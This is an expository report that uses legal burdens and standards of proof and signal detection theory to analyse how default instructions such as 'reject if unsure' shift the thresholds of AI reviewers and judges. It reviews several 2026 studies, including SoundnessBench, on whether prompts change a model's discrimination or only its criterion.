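# How default burdens of proof bias automated AI critics and adjudicators

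## What a default burden of proof is and how its effect is measured

AI models now referee research papers, look for bugs in code, grade mathematical proofs, judge debates, and score transcripts of attempts to make another model misbehave. Some of these models are critics, which report the flaws they find in a piece of work, and others are adjudicators, which give a verdict on it, such as accept or reject. An adjudicator's default is the verdict it gives when the evidence does not settle the matter.

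Suppose a laboratory runs one model over the same hundred manuscripts twice, changing only the end of the prompt from "if you are unsure, accept" to "if you are unsure, reject". Manuscripts with a glaring error should be rejected both times and plainly good ones accepted both times, but some of those in between will get different verdicts. If rejections rise from 20 to 45, the increase alone doesn't show whether the strict instruction made the model read more closely and find real errors it had missed, or only made it reject on less evidence.

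### Burden, standard and prior

Courts must decide cases even when the evidence is inconclusive, and legal theory has separate names for ideas that a phrase like "reject if unsure" combines. The burden of proof determines which side loses if neither side presents evidence. In a criminal trial the prosecution carries the burden, so a trial without evidence ends in acquittal. A reviewer that accepts a manuscript when unsure places the burden on whoever alleges a flaw, while one that rejects when unsure places it on the author, who has to show that the work is sound.

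The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to overturn the default. American civil courts typically require a "preponderance of the evidence" and criminal courts require proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". Many theorists read these phrases as probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the usual figures as more than .5 for the civil standard and something like .95 for the criminal one.

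The burden and standard of proof together determine how probable a flaw must be for a reviewer to reject the work. A reviewer that accepts by default, with a standard of .9, rejects only when the probability of a flaw is above .9. If the burden is reversed and the standard stays the same, the reviewer accepts only work that is more than 90% likely to be sound, so the threshold for rejection drops from .9 to .1. With a standard of .5, reversing the burden changes only the decisions in exact ties. The effect of a default therefore depends on the standard, which the phrase "if you are unsure" does not specify.

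The standard of proof alone can affect the outcome of a case, as *In re Winship* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1970) shows. A New York family court judge found that a twelve-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The boy's lawyer objected that the evidence did not prove this beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge conceded that the finding might have been different under that standard, but made it anyway because state law required only a preponderance of the evidence. The boy faced up to six years in a training school. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that such a charge must be proved beyond a reasonable doubt. The case resembles the laboratory experiment, but with a human adjudicator, because the same judge considered the same evidence under two standards.

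A burden or standard of proof is different from a prior, which is the probability of guilt, or of a flaw in a manuscript, that a reviewer starts from before looking at the particular case. A sensible prior follows the base rate, the share of items that are flawed before any review. Laudan (2013), in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*, argued that the presumption of innocence is an instruction about proof, not an order to begin by thinking guilt unlikely. Jurors probably cannot make themselves believe something without evidence, but they can easily accept that they have seen no proof of guilt yet. The verdict settles only whether the prosecution has proved guilt, so an acquittal leaves open whether the defendant is innocent. Laudan also points to a model instruction that tells jurors to keep presuming innocence until they find guilt proven. This would be absurd as an account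 of belief, since confidence in innocence should fall gradually as the evidence comes in, but it makes sense as an account of whether anyone has proved the charge yet. Since juries convict roughly 80% of the people who go to trial, a prior that followed the facts would lean towards guilt.

Not all Bayesians have given up the prior. Dahlman (2016), in *Prior Probability and the Presumption of Innocence*, treats setting it as a problem that a court under the presumption still has to solve, and notes that if only epistemic considerations count, the prosecutor's choice of this defendant is itself evidence. A commenter under Laudan's post suggested what seems the cleanest arrangement, which is to base the prior on what one knows before seeing the evidence and put the demand for strong proof into the losses. If convicting an innocent person counts as a loss of 99 and acquitting a guilty one as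 a loss of 1, a juror should convict only when the probability of guilt is above .99, whatever the juror's prior.

The same distinction applies to prompts. "Most submissions here contain a serious error" is a claim about the base rate, "Reject if unsure" assigns the burden of proof, and "Reject only if you can name the faulty step" sets a standard of proof. Each of these may change the number of rejections, but an operator who tells the reviewer that most work is bad just to make it strict by default may be giving it false information.

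### The two errors and why they differ in weight

A reviewer can reject sound work, which is a false rejection, or accept flawed work, which is a false acceptance. (In the literature, "false positive" can mean either error, depending on whether the reviewer is seen as looking for quality or for faults.) Justice Harlan's concurrence in *Winship* explains why the law weighs a court's two errors differently. A court can only form a belief about what probably happened, so it will sometimes be wrong, and the standard of proof influences which error it makes. If criminal courts used the civil standard, they would free fewer guilty people but convict many more innocent ones. The choice of standard should therefore, in Harlan's words, "reflect an assessment of the comparative social disutility of each" error. In a private suit over money, a mistake in either direction is about equally bad, but in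 a criminal trial, convicting the innocent is far worse than freeing the guilty. The most famous expression of this weighting, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Legal Concept of Evidence*, is Blackstone's dictum that ten guilty persons should escape rather than one innocent suffer.

Kaplow, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, notes that people also have to set a burden of proof outside courts, as in decisions about promotions, firings and product launches. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, considers how people act in anticipation of decisions as well as the errors in decided cases, because a weaker proof requirement deters more harmful conduct but also discourages useful conduct. Similarly, an author who expects a strict reviewer to reject sound work may never submit it, and counting errors on submitted manuscripts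 will miss that loss.

### Sensitivity and criterion

We need two numbers, instead of a single accuracy score, to tell whether the strict instruction made the laboratory's model a better judge or only a more suspicious one. Both come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception. The theory treats a reviewer as giving each piece of work a score for how flawed it looks and rejecting anything that scores above a cut-off. Flawed work scores higher on average, but its scores overlap with those of sound work, so no cut-off separates the two completely. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages in units of the spread of the scores. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages.

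Nobody has to see the impressions themselves in order to estimate these quantities. Let H be the share of flawed work that the reviewer rejects and F the share of sound work that it rejects. F is then the rate of false rejections and 1 − H the rate of false acceptances, and the pair of error rates is the reviewer's operating point. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the standard formulas:

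d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A negative c means that the reviewer leans towards rejection. If H and F rise by the same amount on the z scale, c falls and d' stays the same, which means the reviewer has only become more inclined to reject. If H rises and F does not, d' rises, which means the reviewer has got better at telling flawed work from sound work.

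Take a reviewer with d' = 1.5, and let a change of default move its criterion from +0.5 to −0.5.

| | c = +0.5 (leans towards accepting) | c = −0.5 (leans towards rejecting) |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed work rejected (H) | 60% | 89% |
| Sound work rejected (F) | 11% | 40% |
| Accuracy when half the items are flawed | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy when a tenth are flawed | 86% | 63% |

The reviewer now catches 89% of the flawed items, up from 60%, but it also wrongly rejects many more of the sound ones. Measuring only one of these groups would be misleading, because the example assumes that the reviewer's ability to tell flawed items from sound ones hasn't changed. Experiments are needed to test whether this ability also stays the same in real models when their instructions change.

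Accuracy does not measure this effect reliably. If half the manuscripts are flawed, switching from the lenient to the strict criterion leaves accuracy unchanged, even though most errors change from false acceptances to false rejections. If only a tenth are flawed, the same switch lowers accuracy by more than twenty points, even though the reviewer is just as able to tell flawed manuscripts from sound ones. In a batch of 1,000 manuscripts with 100 flawed ones, the lenient criterion produces about 40 false acceptances and 95 false rejections, and the strict criterion about 11 and 361. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so false rejections dominate when most manuscripts are sound. A reviewer that accepted all 1,000 unread would score 90%, higher than under either criterion.

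*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of the same thing, in which two AI judges were tested on 1,000 model responses, 8.3% of which violated a policy. Judge A missed 20 of the 83 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses. Judge B missed 36 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge B has the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%. The paper instead recommends balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of violations caught and the share of acceptable responses passed. This measure does not depend on the base rate, and Judge A scores higher on it, .81 to .75. A closely related measure is Youden's J, which is H − F in the present notation. If one model truly breaks the rules ten percentage points more often than another, a judge with a J of .6 will on average report a gap of six points, so a higher J is better for comparing models.

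However, balanced accuracy does not isolate sensitivity. The reviewer in the table has a balanced accuracy of 75% at either criterion but would have 77% at c = 0 with the same sensitivity. The counts that Collot and colleagues report give a d' of about 1.8 for Judge A and 1.6 for Judge B, with criteria of about 0.2 and 0.6. Judge A is therefore somewhat more sensitive and also has a considerably lower threshold for flagging. Which judge a product should use depends on how bad each kind of error is. Judge A catches 16 more violations but wrongly flags 64 more responses, so it is the better choice only if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a wrong flag.

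Two judges can even share a balanced accuracy and behave in opposite ways. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, report this for two small models on a benchmark that asks whether a situation calls for a software tool. Gemma-2-9b scored .65 and Phi-3.5-mini .64. Gemma rarely called the tool even where it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. When Dong and colleagues trained models to act more readily, accuracy rose in those that had started out reluctant and fell in those that had started out too ready. (They use the same formula for c, but the response they count is acting, so their positive values mean reluctance to act. Here a positive value means reluctance to reject.)

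The formulas assume that the impressions of flawed and sound work are equally spread out, which may not be true of language models. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three small models answer factual questions and used the probability each assigned to its own answer as the evidence. If the spreads were equal, z(H) would rise by 1 whenever z(F) rose by 1, giving a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes between .52 and .84. With a slope of .6, moving the cut-off far enough to raise z(F) by 1 raises z(H) by only .6, so the calculated d' falls by .4 even though only the cut-off has changed. A small drop in d' after a change of default is therefore weak evidence that judgement got worse. It is safer to measure a reviewer at several cut-offs and see whether the points lie on one curve. Cacioli also found that changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed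 measured sensitivity and criterion together, so an experimenter who varies the default should hold temperature fixed.

The criterion measures any bias toward one response, whatever the cause. Dong and colleagues reversed some of their questions so that "no" meant "act", and found four models whose apparent caution was mostly a bias toward the word "no". A reviewer that answers "no" to "Is this proof correct?" more often than it should may have a strict default, or it may have the same word bias. Also asking "Does this proof contain an error?" would help distinguish the two.

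### Where the line should go

The costs of the two errors determine where a reviewer ought to draw its line. Let p be the probability that a piece of work is flawed, given everything the reviewer has seen. Rejecting it is a mistake if the work is sound, so rejection has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false rejection. Accepting it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a false acceptance. Rejection is the cheaper verdict when

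p > (cost of a false rejection) / (cost of a false rejection + cost of a false acceptance)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the same rule for trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court should convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds .9. If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is .5. For a reviewer whose false acceptances are nine times as bad as its false rejections, the threshold for rejection is .1. Only the ratio matters, so neither error needs a monetary value. The rule leaves out the benefits of correct verdicts, which a fuller calculation would include. The Encyclopedia also warns that a threshold of .9 does not guarantee nine wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. The errors that actually occur depend on how many cases fall near the threshold.

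The rule omits the base rate because p already includes it, but the best criterion depends on it. Locke and Robinson give that criterion as c = ln β / d'. If correct verdicts do no harm, β is the ratio of sound to flawed items multiplied by the ratio of the harm from a false rejection to the harm from a false acceptance. Suppose again that d' is 1.5 and a tenth of the items are flawed. If the two errors are equally harmful, β is 9 and the best criterion is about +1.5, at which the reviewer reaches 91% accuracy but accepts three quarters of the flawed work. An operator who tunes a reviewer for accuracy gets this result, because accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad. If a false acceptance is nine times as harmful as a false rejection, the two ratios cancel and the best criterion is 0. If it is still nine times as harmful but half the items are flawed, the best criterion is about −1.5,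 and the reviewer should reject three quarters of the sound work. A criterion that suits one stream of submissions can therefore be badly wrong for another, even when the relative harm of the two errors is the same.

A default stated in words, such as "Reject if unsure", has no fixed place on this scale because it doesn't specify how unsure the reviewer has to be. A model could follow that instruction by rejecting whenever the chance of a flaw is above 40%, above 10% or above 2%. By the cost rule, these thresholds correspond to treating a false acceptance as 1.5, 9 and 49 times as bad as a false rejection, respectively.

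Courts have long had the same trouble putting standards of proof into words. They have paraphrased "beyond a reasonable doubt" as "moral certainty", and as proof on which a reasonable person would act without hesitation in the most important private affairs, while another court held that definitions only "muddy the water". *The Reasonable and the Relevant* reports that writers often gloss the phrase as a 90% or a 95% probability of guilt. A 90% threshold treats a false conviction as 9 times as bad as a false acquittal, and a 95% threshold treats it as 19 times as bad. Harlan called the verbal standards "quantitatively imprecise" but held that they still convey different degrees of confidence, and the family court judge in *Winship* plainly did distinguish between them. The wording of a standard can therefore move an adjudicator in the intended direction, but measuring how far requires testing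 the adjudicator on work whose flaws the experimenter already knows.

Letting a reviewer answer "cannot tell" does not remove the need for a default. AI judges do not reliably use that option. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that some AI judges ruled for or against a claim even when the correct verdict was "undecided" and their instructions allowed it. And if a reviewer does answer "cannot tell" on a manuscript, someone still has to decide whether to publish it.

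## Do instructions change a model's judgement or only its threshold?

The family court judge in *Winship* could apply two standards of proof to the same evidence and understand it equally well under both. A language model told to be stricter might read the evidence differently as well as require more of it. Four studies from 2026 offer evidence on whether this happens. None tested a reviewer of papers or proofs, but their tasks had known answers, so it is possible to distinguish a change in sensitivity from a change in criterion.

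### Telling a model how many texts are AI-written

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six language models of 4 to 12 billion parameters whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts were 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock tested a base version of each model, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, trained further as an assistant. Some prompts included a sentence saying that AI had written 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study. This sentence contains no information about any particular text, so it should change how readily a model answers "AI" without helping it tell the two kinds apart. It states a base rate rather than a burden of proof, but signal detection theory predicts that either would move only the criterion, which is the model's threshold for answering "AI".

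Laubrock scored each text by the log probability the model gave to the answer "AI" minus the log probability it gave to "human". The AUC is the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one, and d' is √2 × z(AUC). Both depend only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves d' unchanged. The criterion, c, depends on how many texts score above zero, where "AI" becomes the likelier answer. If "AI" counts as the rejection, a negative c again means that the model leans towards rejection.

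Laubrock compared the 20% and 80% prompts 72 times, once for each combination of model, version, set of texts and order of the answer options. The criterion (c) moved in 48 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at either share, so the criterion could hardly move. Across all 72, c changed by 1.19 on average and sensitivity (d') by 0.14. The cleanest test is the 14 comparisons in which the model never gave one answer to 98% or more of the texts. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and d' in 3, and d' changed by 0.10 on average.

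The base-rate sentence therefore mainly shifted the criterion (c), but it also affected sensitivity (d'), which changed reliably in 28 of the 72 comparisons, rising in some and falling in others. These changes were small compared with the shift in c, but most of these models had little sensitivity to begin with, and many had a d' between −0.5 and +0.5.

The criterion, c, also moved for reasons unrelated to evidence or base rates. Swapping the order of the two answer options changed it by 0.78 on average. The base version of OLMo 2 labelled 89% of chat messages "AI" with one order and 0% with the other. An experimenter who changes a reviewer's default and rewords the answer options at the same time could easily mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the default.

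Some of the models had a negative d', meaning they rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. The post-trained Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the scores are in the wrong order. Adding sixteen correctly labelled examples to the prompt raised d' reliably in 8 of 11 tests on the chat messages and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. The base version of Gemma 3 4B went from −0.21 to +0.48 on the chats. So a prompt can improve a model's judgement when it contains information about what to look for, which "reject if unsure" does not.

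### How far a stated base rate should move an answer

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is AI-written are the odds before reading it multiplied by how strongly the text points to AI. If 20% of texts are AI-written, the starting odds are 1 to 4, and if 80% are, they are 4 to 1. Raising the share from 20% to 80% therefore multiplies the odds for every text by 16, which adds ln 16, or 2.77, to every score. Laubrock found that none of the models came close to this shift in both versions.

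| Model | Shift in score, base version | Shift in score, post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 | 10.65 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 10.93 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.41 | 6.25 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 5.39 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.40 | 3.67 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| Bayes' rule | 2.77 | 2.77 |

All the base models changed the odds less than Bayes' rule requires, while five of the six post-trained models changed them more, some far more. When the correct change was to multiply the odds by 16, the base version of Gemma 3 4B multiplied them by about 1.2 and the post-trained Gemma 3 12B by about 56,000. A post-trained reviewer told that most submissions are flawed may therefore treat nearly any submission as flawed.

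The size of the shift also depended on the wording. When the sentence gave the human share before the AI share, the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61, although both versions state the same fact. Part of the overreaction occurs because post-trained models tend to give extreme scores in general. Their scores varied much more from text to text, and relative to that variation, the base rate's influence rose in five families and fell in OLMo 3 Think.

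The base models added nearly the same amount to every text's score, which keeps the texts in the same order. The post-trained models added very different amounts to different texts. Uneven shifts can reorder the texts, which is one way a sentence meant to move only the threshold could also change d'.

### Moving the threshold inside a model

A criterion estimated on one benchmark is hard to compare with one from another, because each benchmark has its own mix of easy and hard examples. Dong and colleagues therefore built a test with a fixed zero point. Each of its 1,880 questions describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. A rule gives the strength of the case for acting:

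evidence score = |v| − |v + m|

Here v is how far the situation is from normal and m is how far the tool moves it. A very dry room is at −2 and a humidifier adds 2, so using it scores 2 − 0 = +2. A dangerously wet room is at +3, so using the same humidifier scores 3 − 5 = −2. The right answer is "yes" whenever the score is above zero.

Dong and colleagues then fitted a curve to how often each model said "yes" at each score:

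P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(score − τ)))

The slope *a* measures sensitivity, since a model that can tell good uses from bad ones switches from "no" to "yes" over a narrow range of scores. The crossing point τ, the score at which the fitted curve reaches one half, measures the criterion, and a positive value means reluctance to act. Of the 44 models tested, 21 answered without extended reasoning and had a well-determined τ, which was positive in 18. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10 despite being the same size. Within a family, the slope mostly rose with model size, as one would expect of an ability.

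The crossing point depends partly on sensitivity. It closely follows c divided by d', so it moves towards zero when a model gets better at the task, even if c stays the same. In 9 of the 21 models, the share of "yes" answers never reached one half, so τ is an extrapolation for those models.

The models also responded to the direction of the evidence but hardly to its amount. No model said "yes" reliably more often at a score of +3 than at +1. If reviewers behave the same way, they may have trouble applying a graded standard, such as an instruction to reject only for serious flaws.

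Two interventions moved the criterion (c) while largely preserving sensitivity (d'). One was activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state as it runs. On a benchmark about when to call a software tool, steering lowered Mistral-Small-24B's c from +0.39 to −0.13 and raised its rate of tool calls from 37% to 55%, while accuracy fell by about three points. Dong and colleagues selected the steering strength from settings that kept d' within 25% of its original value, so this result is not strong evidence that steering preserves sensitivity.

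The other intervention gives better evidence. Dong and colleagues trained four models to reproduce the answers of their own steered copies, then tested them on questions that were not used in training.

| Model | a before | a after | τ before | τ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | +2.33 | −2.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | +1.88 | +0.86 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | +2.17 | +0.30 |
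| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | +3.47 | +0.19 |

None of the changes in slope was significant, but the data for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B were too noisy to rule out a real change. On five other benchmarks, every model's AUC stayed within 0.02 of its earlier value, which is the strongest evidence that the models kept their sensitivity. Training instead on the correct answers raised the slope by about 0.5 to 1.2, raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points, and brought τ close to zero. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over to the other benchmarks.

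These results come from steering and retraining rather than instructions, so they show only that a model's threshold can move without its sensitivity changing. The reversed questions also showed that much of the shift on the yes/no questions was word bias, a greater tendency to answer "yes" whichever way the question was worded.

### Temperature and a cautious prompt

Temperature looks like another way to set a threshold, because it rescales the probabilities a model assigns to its next word without changing what the model has learned. Cacioli predicted before the experiment that temperature would shift the criterion but not sensitivity, meaning how well a model's probability for its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones. The three models each answered 8,000 trivia and search questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in all.

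The prediction failed because the AUC did not stay constant as the criterion shifted, but rose by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest and highest temperatures. The rise did not reflect greater knowledge, and one model's accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 59% to 34%. Temperature changes which answer a model gives as well as how probable that answer is, so the models were in effect judging different answers at each setting. Similarly, when a reviewer writes out its reasoning before its verdict, a new instruction can change the reasoning the verdict is based on.

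The spreads Cacioli found were most unequal in the two instruction-tuned models. On the trivia questions, at a temperature of 1, the slope relating z(H) to z(F) was 0.63 and 0.57 for those two and 0.78 for the base model. A d' calculated from a single pair of error rates is therefore probably least reliable for instruction-tuned models, which are the ones people use as reviewers.

An exploratory part of the study comes closest to testing a default. Cacioli gave the two instruction-tuned models a system prompt telling them to be conservative. The criterion moved by only 0.01 to 0.11, towards confidence on Cacioli's scale. Sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25, and the models refused to answer 8% to 11% of the questions. This contradicts the idea that prompts move only the criterion, but the models never had to give a verdict. Cacioli inferred their confidence from word probabilities, and that measure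 might not change even if a prompt made a model more cautious about what it accepts or rejects.

### Preferences between identical inputs

Light sensors produce a small current, called dark current, even in complete darkness. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, looked for an equivalent in AI judges that compare two answers. They gave three judges pairs of empty answers, blank answers or identical texts, and let them declare a tie. Llama-3.1-8B still stated a preference in 67% of 120 trials, while Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B never did.

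Allowing ties was therefore enough to stop two of the judges from stating preferences between identical inputs. It worked less well when two answers covered the same required points in different words. Llama stated a preference in every trial, Qwen2.5-14B in 99% and Qwen2.5-32B in 26%. Usami and colleagues showed each pair in both orders to find out what drove the preferences. Llama chose the same position both times in 97% of pairs. Qwen2.5-14B did so in 53% and chose the same text both times in another 45%, so it was responding partly to position and partly to wording.

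Usami and colleagues then told Qwen2.5-32B more firmly to declare a tie when answers differed only in wording, style or length. They also measured how often the model picked the better answer when one covered more of the required points.

| Qwen2.5-32B | Ties allowed | Strict tie instruction |
|---|---|---|
| States a preference between equally good answers | 26% | 0% |
| Picks the better answer when it has one more point | 94% | 50% |
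| Picks the better answer when it has five more points | 100% | 100% |

The strict instruction removed the false preferences, but the judge now missed half of the small differences. It called those pairs ties and never picked the worse answer. Usami and colleagues concluded that "prompting moves the criterion, not the resolution", using "resolution" to mean roughly what this report calls sensitivity.

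The figures are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. If any stated preference counts as a detected difference, the first column gives a d' of about 2.2. The second column has no false preferences in 120 trials, so the true rate could be up to 3%, and d' could be anything from about 1.9 upwards. Usami and colleagues withdrew, in a later revision, the claim that the criterion had changed without a loss of resolution.

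The revision includes an exploratory test on computer code in which a strict instruction may have done more than move the threshold. The judge, Qwen3.8, compared two programs while the prompt also showed a third that it was not allowed to choose. When the two programs were equivalent, it failed to declare a tie in 14% of trials under a neutral instruction and 3% under a strict one. When one was faulty, it picked the correct program in 98% of trials under both instructions. Reducing false preferences without missing more real differences would be an improvement in judgement, but the test had only 32 tasks of each kind.

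### When a model gives only one answer

Signal detection theory can reveal very little about a reviewer that rejects everything, as some AI reviewers of research do under a strict default. H and F are both 100%, and z(100%) is infinite, so d' is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. A reviewer with excellent sensitivity and one with none would produce the same record if both set thresholds strict enough to reject everything.

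Researchers usually avoid infinite values by adding 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total number of items, as Dong and colleagues did on their external benchmarks. For a reviewer that rejects everything, the corrected values depend only on how many items of each kind the experimenter used. With 50 flawed and 50 sound items, d' is 0 and c is about −2.3. With 500 of each, c is about −3.1, although the reviewer has behaved the same way. With 20 flawed and 200 sound items, d' is about −0.8, which wrongly suggests that the reviewer rejects sound items more readily than flawed ones. On their own test, Dong and colleagues reported no slope or crossing point for Qwen3-0.6B, which answered "yes" to essentially everything. Its accuracy was 50%, which a rule that always answers "no" would also score.

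One-sided answers can also hide a large response to an instruction. The stated base rate moved the scores of Laubrock's post-trained Qwen3 8B by 3.67, more than Bayes' rule calls for, but its measured criterion moved by only 0.07 because nearly all the scores stayed on the same side of the decision threshold. Someone who saw only the one-word answers would have concluded that the model ignored the base rate. Laubrock could see the shift in the underlying probabilities, and could also use them to estimate d' when the answers hardly varied. If an AI reviewer's provider doesn't expose those probabilities, an experimenter can ask for a graded rating instead of a verdict, or try weaker instructions until the reviewer accepts some items and rejects others.

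## AI reviewers of research told to reject when in doubt

Systems that run their own experiments need to drop bad ideas before spending money on them, and language models can do that screening. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do it and how much a strict default changes their verdicts. Twelve models read 1,099 machine-learning research proposals and judged whether the planned experiments could properly test each hypothesis. They judged each proposal once with a standard prompt and once with an "aggressive" prompt, which told them to rate its soundness "low" unless the evidence clearly showed that it was high. On average, the strict prompt cut the share of unsound proposals that the models accepted from 74.0% to 19.9%, but raised the share of sound proposals that they rejected from 8.2% to 63.8%.

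### Where the labels come from

The proposals come from papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference whose reviewers score soundness separately from novelty and presentation. From 35,209 submissions, Ho and colleagues kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed closely. They labeled the 641 papers with an average soundness score of 3 or more "high" (sound) and the 458 with a score of 2 or less "low" (unsound). Another model then extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper, leaving out the results.

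The conference reviewers had read the whole paper, so some of their low scores may reflect problems that don't show in the proposal. To check this, twelve machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. The published scores imply that these experts called about 74% of them unsound, compared with 64% under the conference labels, and that the two sets of labels match for roughly four proposals in five. Only one expert judged each proposal, so agreement between experts is unknown. Still, under the standard prompt the models accepted 64.8% of the proposals the experts called unsound, almost the same as the 65.3% under the conference labels. Labels based on information the models lacked therefore don't fully explain their leniency.

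Ho and colleagues also dropped every paper with a middling score, so these large shifts occurred on proposals that human reviewers had found clearly good or clearly bad, even though an instruction about what to do when unsure ought to matter most for borderline work.

The strict prompt raised the standard of proof as well as placing the burden of proof on the proposal, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The prompt cast the model as a "strict ML area chair", required "clear, concrete, and compelling evidence" of rigour, and listed faults to penalise, such as weak baselines and vague methods.

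### One prompt, very different shifts

The table gives error rates for six of the models, with d' and c calculated from them. A positive c means the model leans towards accepting. Each cell shows the result under the standard prompt first and the strict prompt second.

| Model | False acceptance | False rejection | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35% → 0% | 25% → 100% | 1.04 → undefined | +0.14 → undefined |
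| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% → 28% | 3% → 34% | 1.33 → 1.01 | +1.24 → −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% → 6% | 5% → 81% | 1.30 → 0.70 | +0.98 → −1.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% → 24% | 2% → 40% | 1.22 → 0.98 | +1.46 → −0.23 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 98% → 61% | 1% → 24% | 0.46 → 0.44 | +2.28 → +0.49 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 86% → 50% | 15% → 53% | −0.07 → −0.07 | +1.05 → −0.04 |
| Mean rates of all 12 | 74% → 20% | 8% → 64% | 0.75 → 0.49 | +1.02 → −0.60 |

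The bottom row is only a rough guide, because the d' of an average error rate is not the average of the models' d' values, and because two of the twelve models rejected everything or nearly everything under the strict prompt. When d' is calculated separately for each of the other ten models, it averages 0.85 under the standard prompt and 0.64 under the strict one. It fell by about 0.2 to 0.6 in seven of them and hardly changed in the other three.

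That fall is too small to show that the strict prompt made the models worse judges. In the seven models whose d' fell, z(H) rose by 0.76 to 0.92 for every rise of 1 in z(F), so unequal spreads of the kind Cacioli found could explain the whole decline. The criterion moved by nearly 2 on average across the ten models. The strict prompt mostly made the models more likely to reject, with no clear sign that it helped them tell good proposals from bad.

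GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099 proposals, and GPT-5.4-mini rejected all but one. GPT-5.4 did this despite being able to judge them. Under the standard prompt, its two error rates were closer together than those of the other eleven models. Ho and colleagues also took 100 sound proposals and swapped their datasets and metrics for ones from an unrelated field. GPT-5.4 had approved 77 of the originals but approved only one of the altered versions, a d' of about 3. It is much better at spotting gross mismatches like these than the subtler weaknesses of real proposals.

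The strict prompt's wording may explain the blanket rejection. It told models to prefer "low" if information was incomplete or ambiguous, and a short proposal with no results always leaves something out. A model that applied this rule literally would reject every proposal, while one that read it as general advice to be cautious would not.

To test whether the strict models had found real flaws that the conference reviewers missed, Ho and colleagues looked at papers that ICLR had chosen for talks or spotlights, which had passed a further round of selection. The average false rejection rate on these was 61.3%, only slightly below the 63.8% on all sound proposals, and GPT-5.4 rejected all of the talk and spotlight papers.

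Kimi Linear showed no measurable ability to tell sound proposals from unsound ones. The strict prompt raised its rejection rate from about one in seven to about one in two for both kinds. LLaMA 3.3 accepted nearly everything at first and still leaned towards acceptance after being told to reject by default.

In the Qwen3.5 family, the 35-billion-parameter model was more lenient than the 2-billion one but also better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Under the standard prompt, the share of unsound proposals rejected fell from 31.0% in the smaller model to 19.2% in the larger. Ho and colleagues read this as growing permissiveness, but the share of sound proposals recognised also rose, from 71.8% to 92.8%. From these rates, d' (discrimination) rises from about 0.1 to 0.6 and c (leniency) from about +0.5 to +1.2.

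The leniency did not come from training the model as an assistant either. The base and instruction-tuned versions of the 35-billion-parameter model had almost identical error rates under the standard prompt. The strict prompt shifted the base version more, so that it recognised 3.4% of sound proposals while the tuned version recognised 17.2%. By contrast, Laubrock found that stating base rates shifted base models less than post-trained ones, so a model's response to one kind of instruction is a poor guide to its response to another.

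### How Opus scored higher without judging better

Ho and colleagues summarise performance with Macro F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for each verdict. A verdict's F1 score is high if the model gives that verdict to most of the proposals that deserve it and to few that don't. Under the strict prompt, Macro F1 rose for six models and fell for the other six. Claude Opus 4.6's d' fell from 1.33 to 1.01 even though its Macro F1 rose from 60.2 to 69.1, a rise that could be mistaken for better judgement.

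Under the standard prompt, Opus made about 329 false acceptances and 18 false rejections. Under the strict prompt, it made about 127 false acceptances and 215 false rejections. The total hardly changed, from 347 errors to 342, but the errors were more evenly divided. Its F1 for "low" verdicts rose from about .43 to .66, while its F1 for "high" verdicts fell only from .78 to .71, so its macro F1, the average of the two, rose. Opus had been far too lenient under the standard prompt, and the strict prompt happened to bring its errors close to an even balance.

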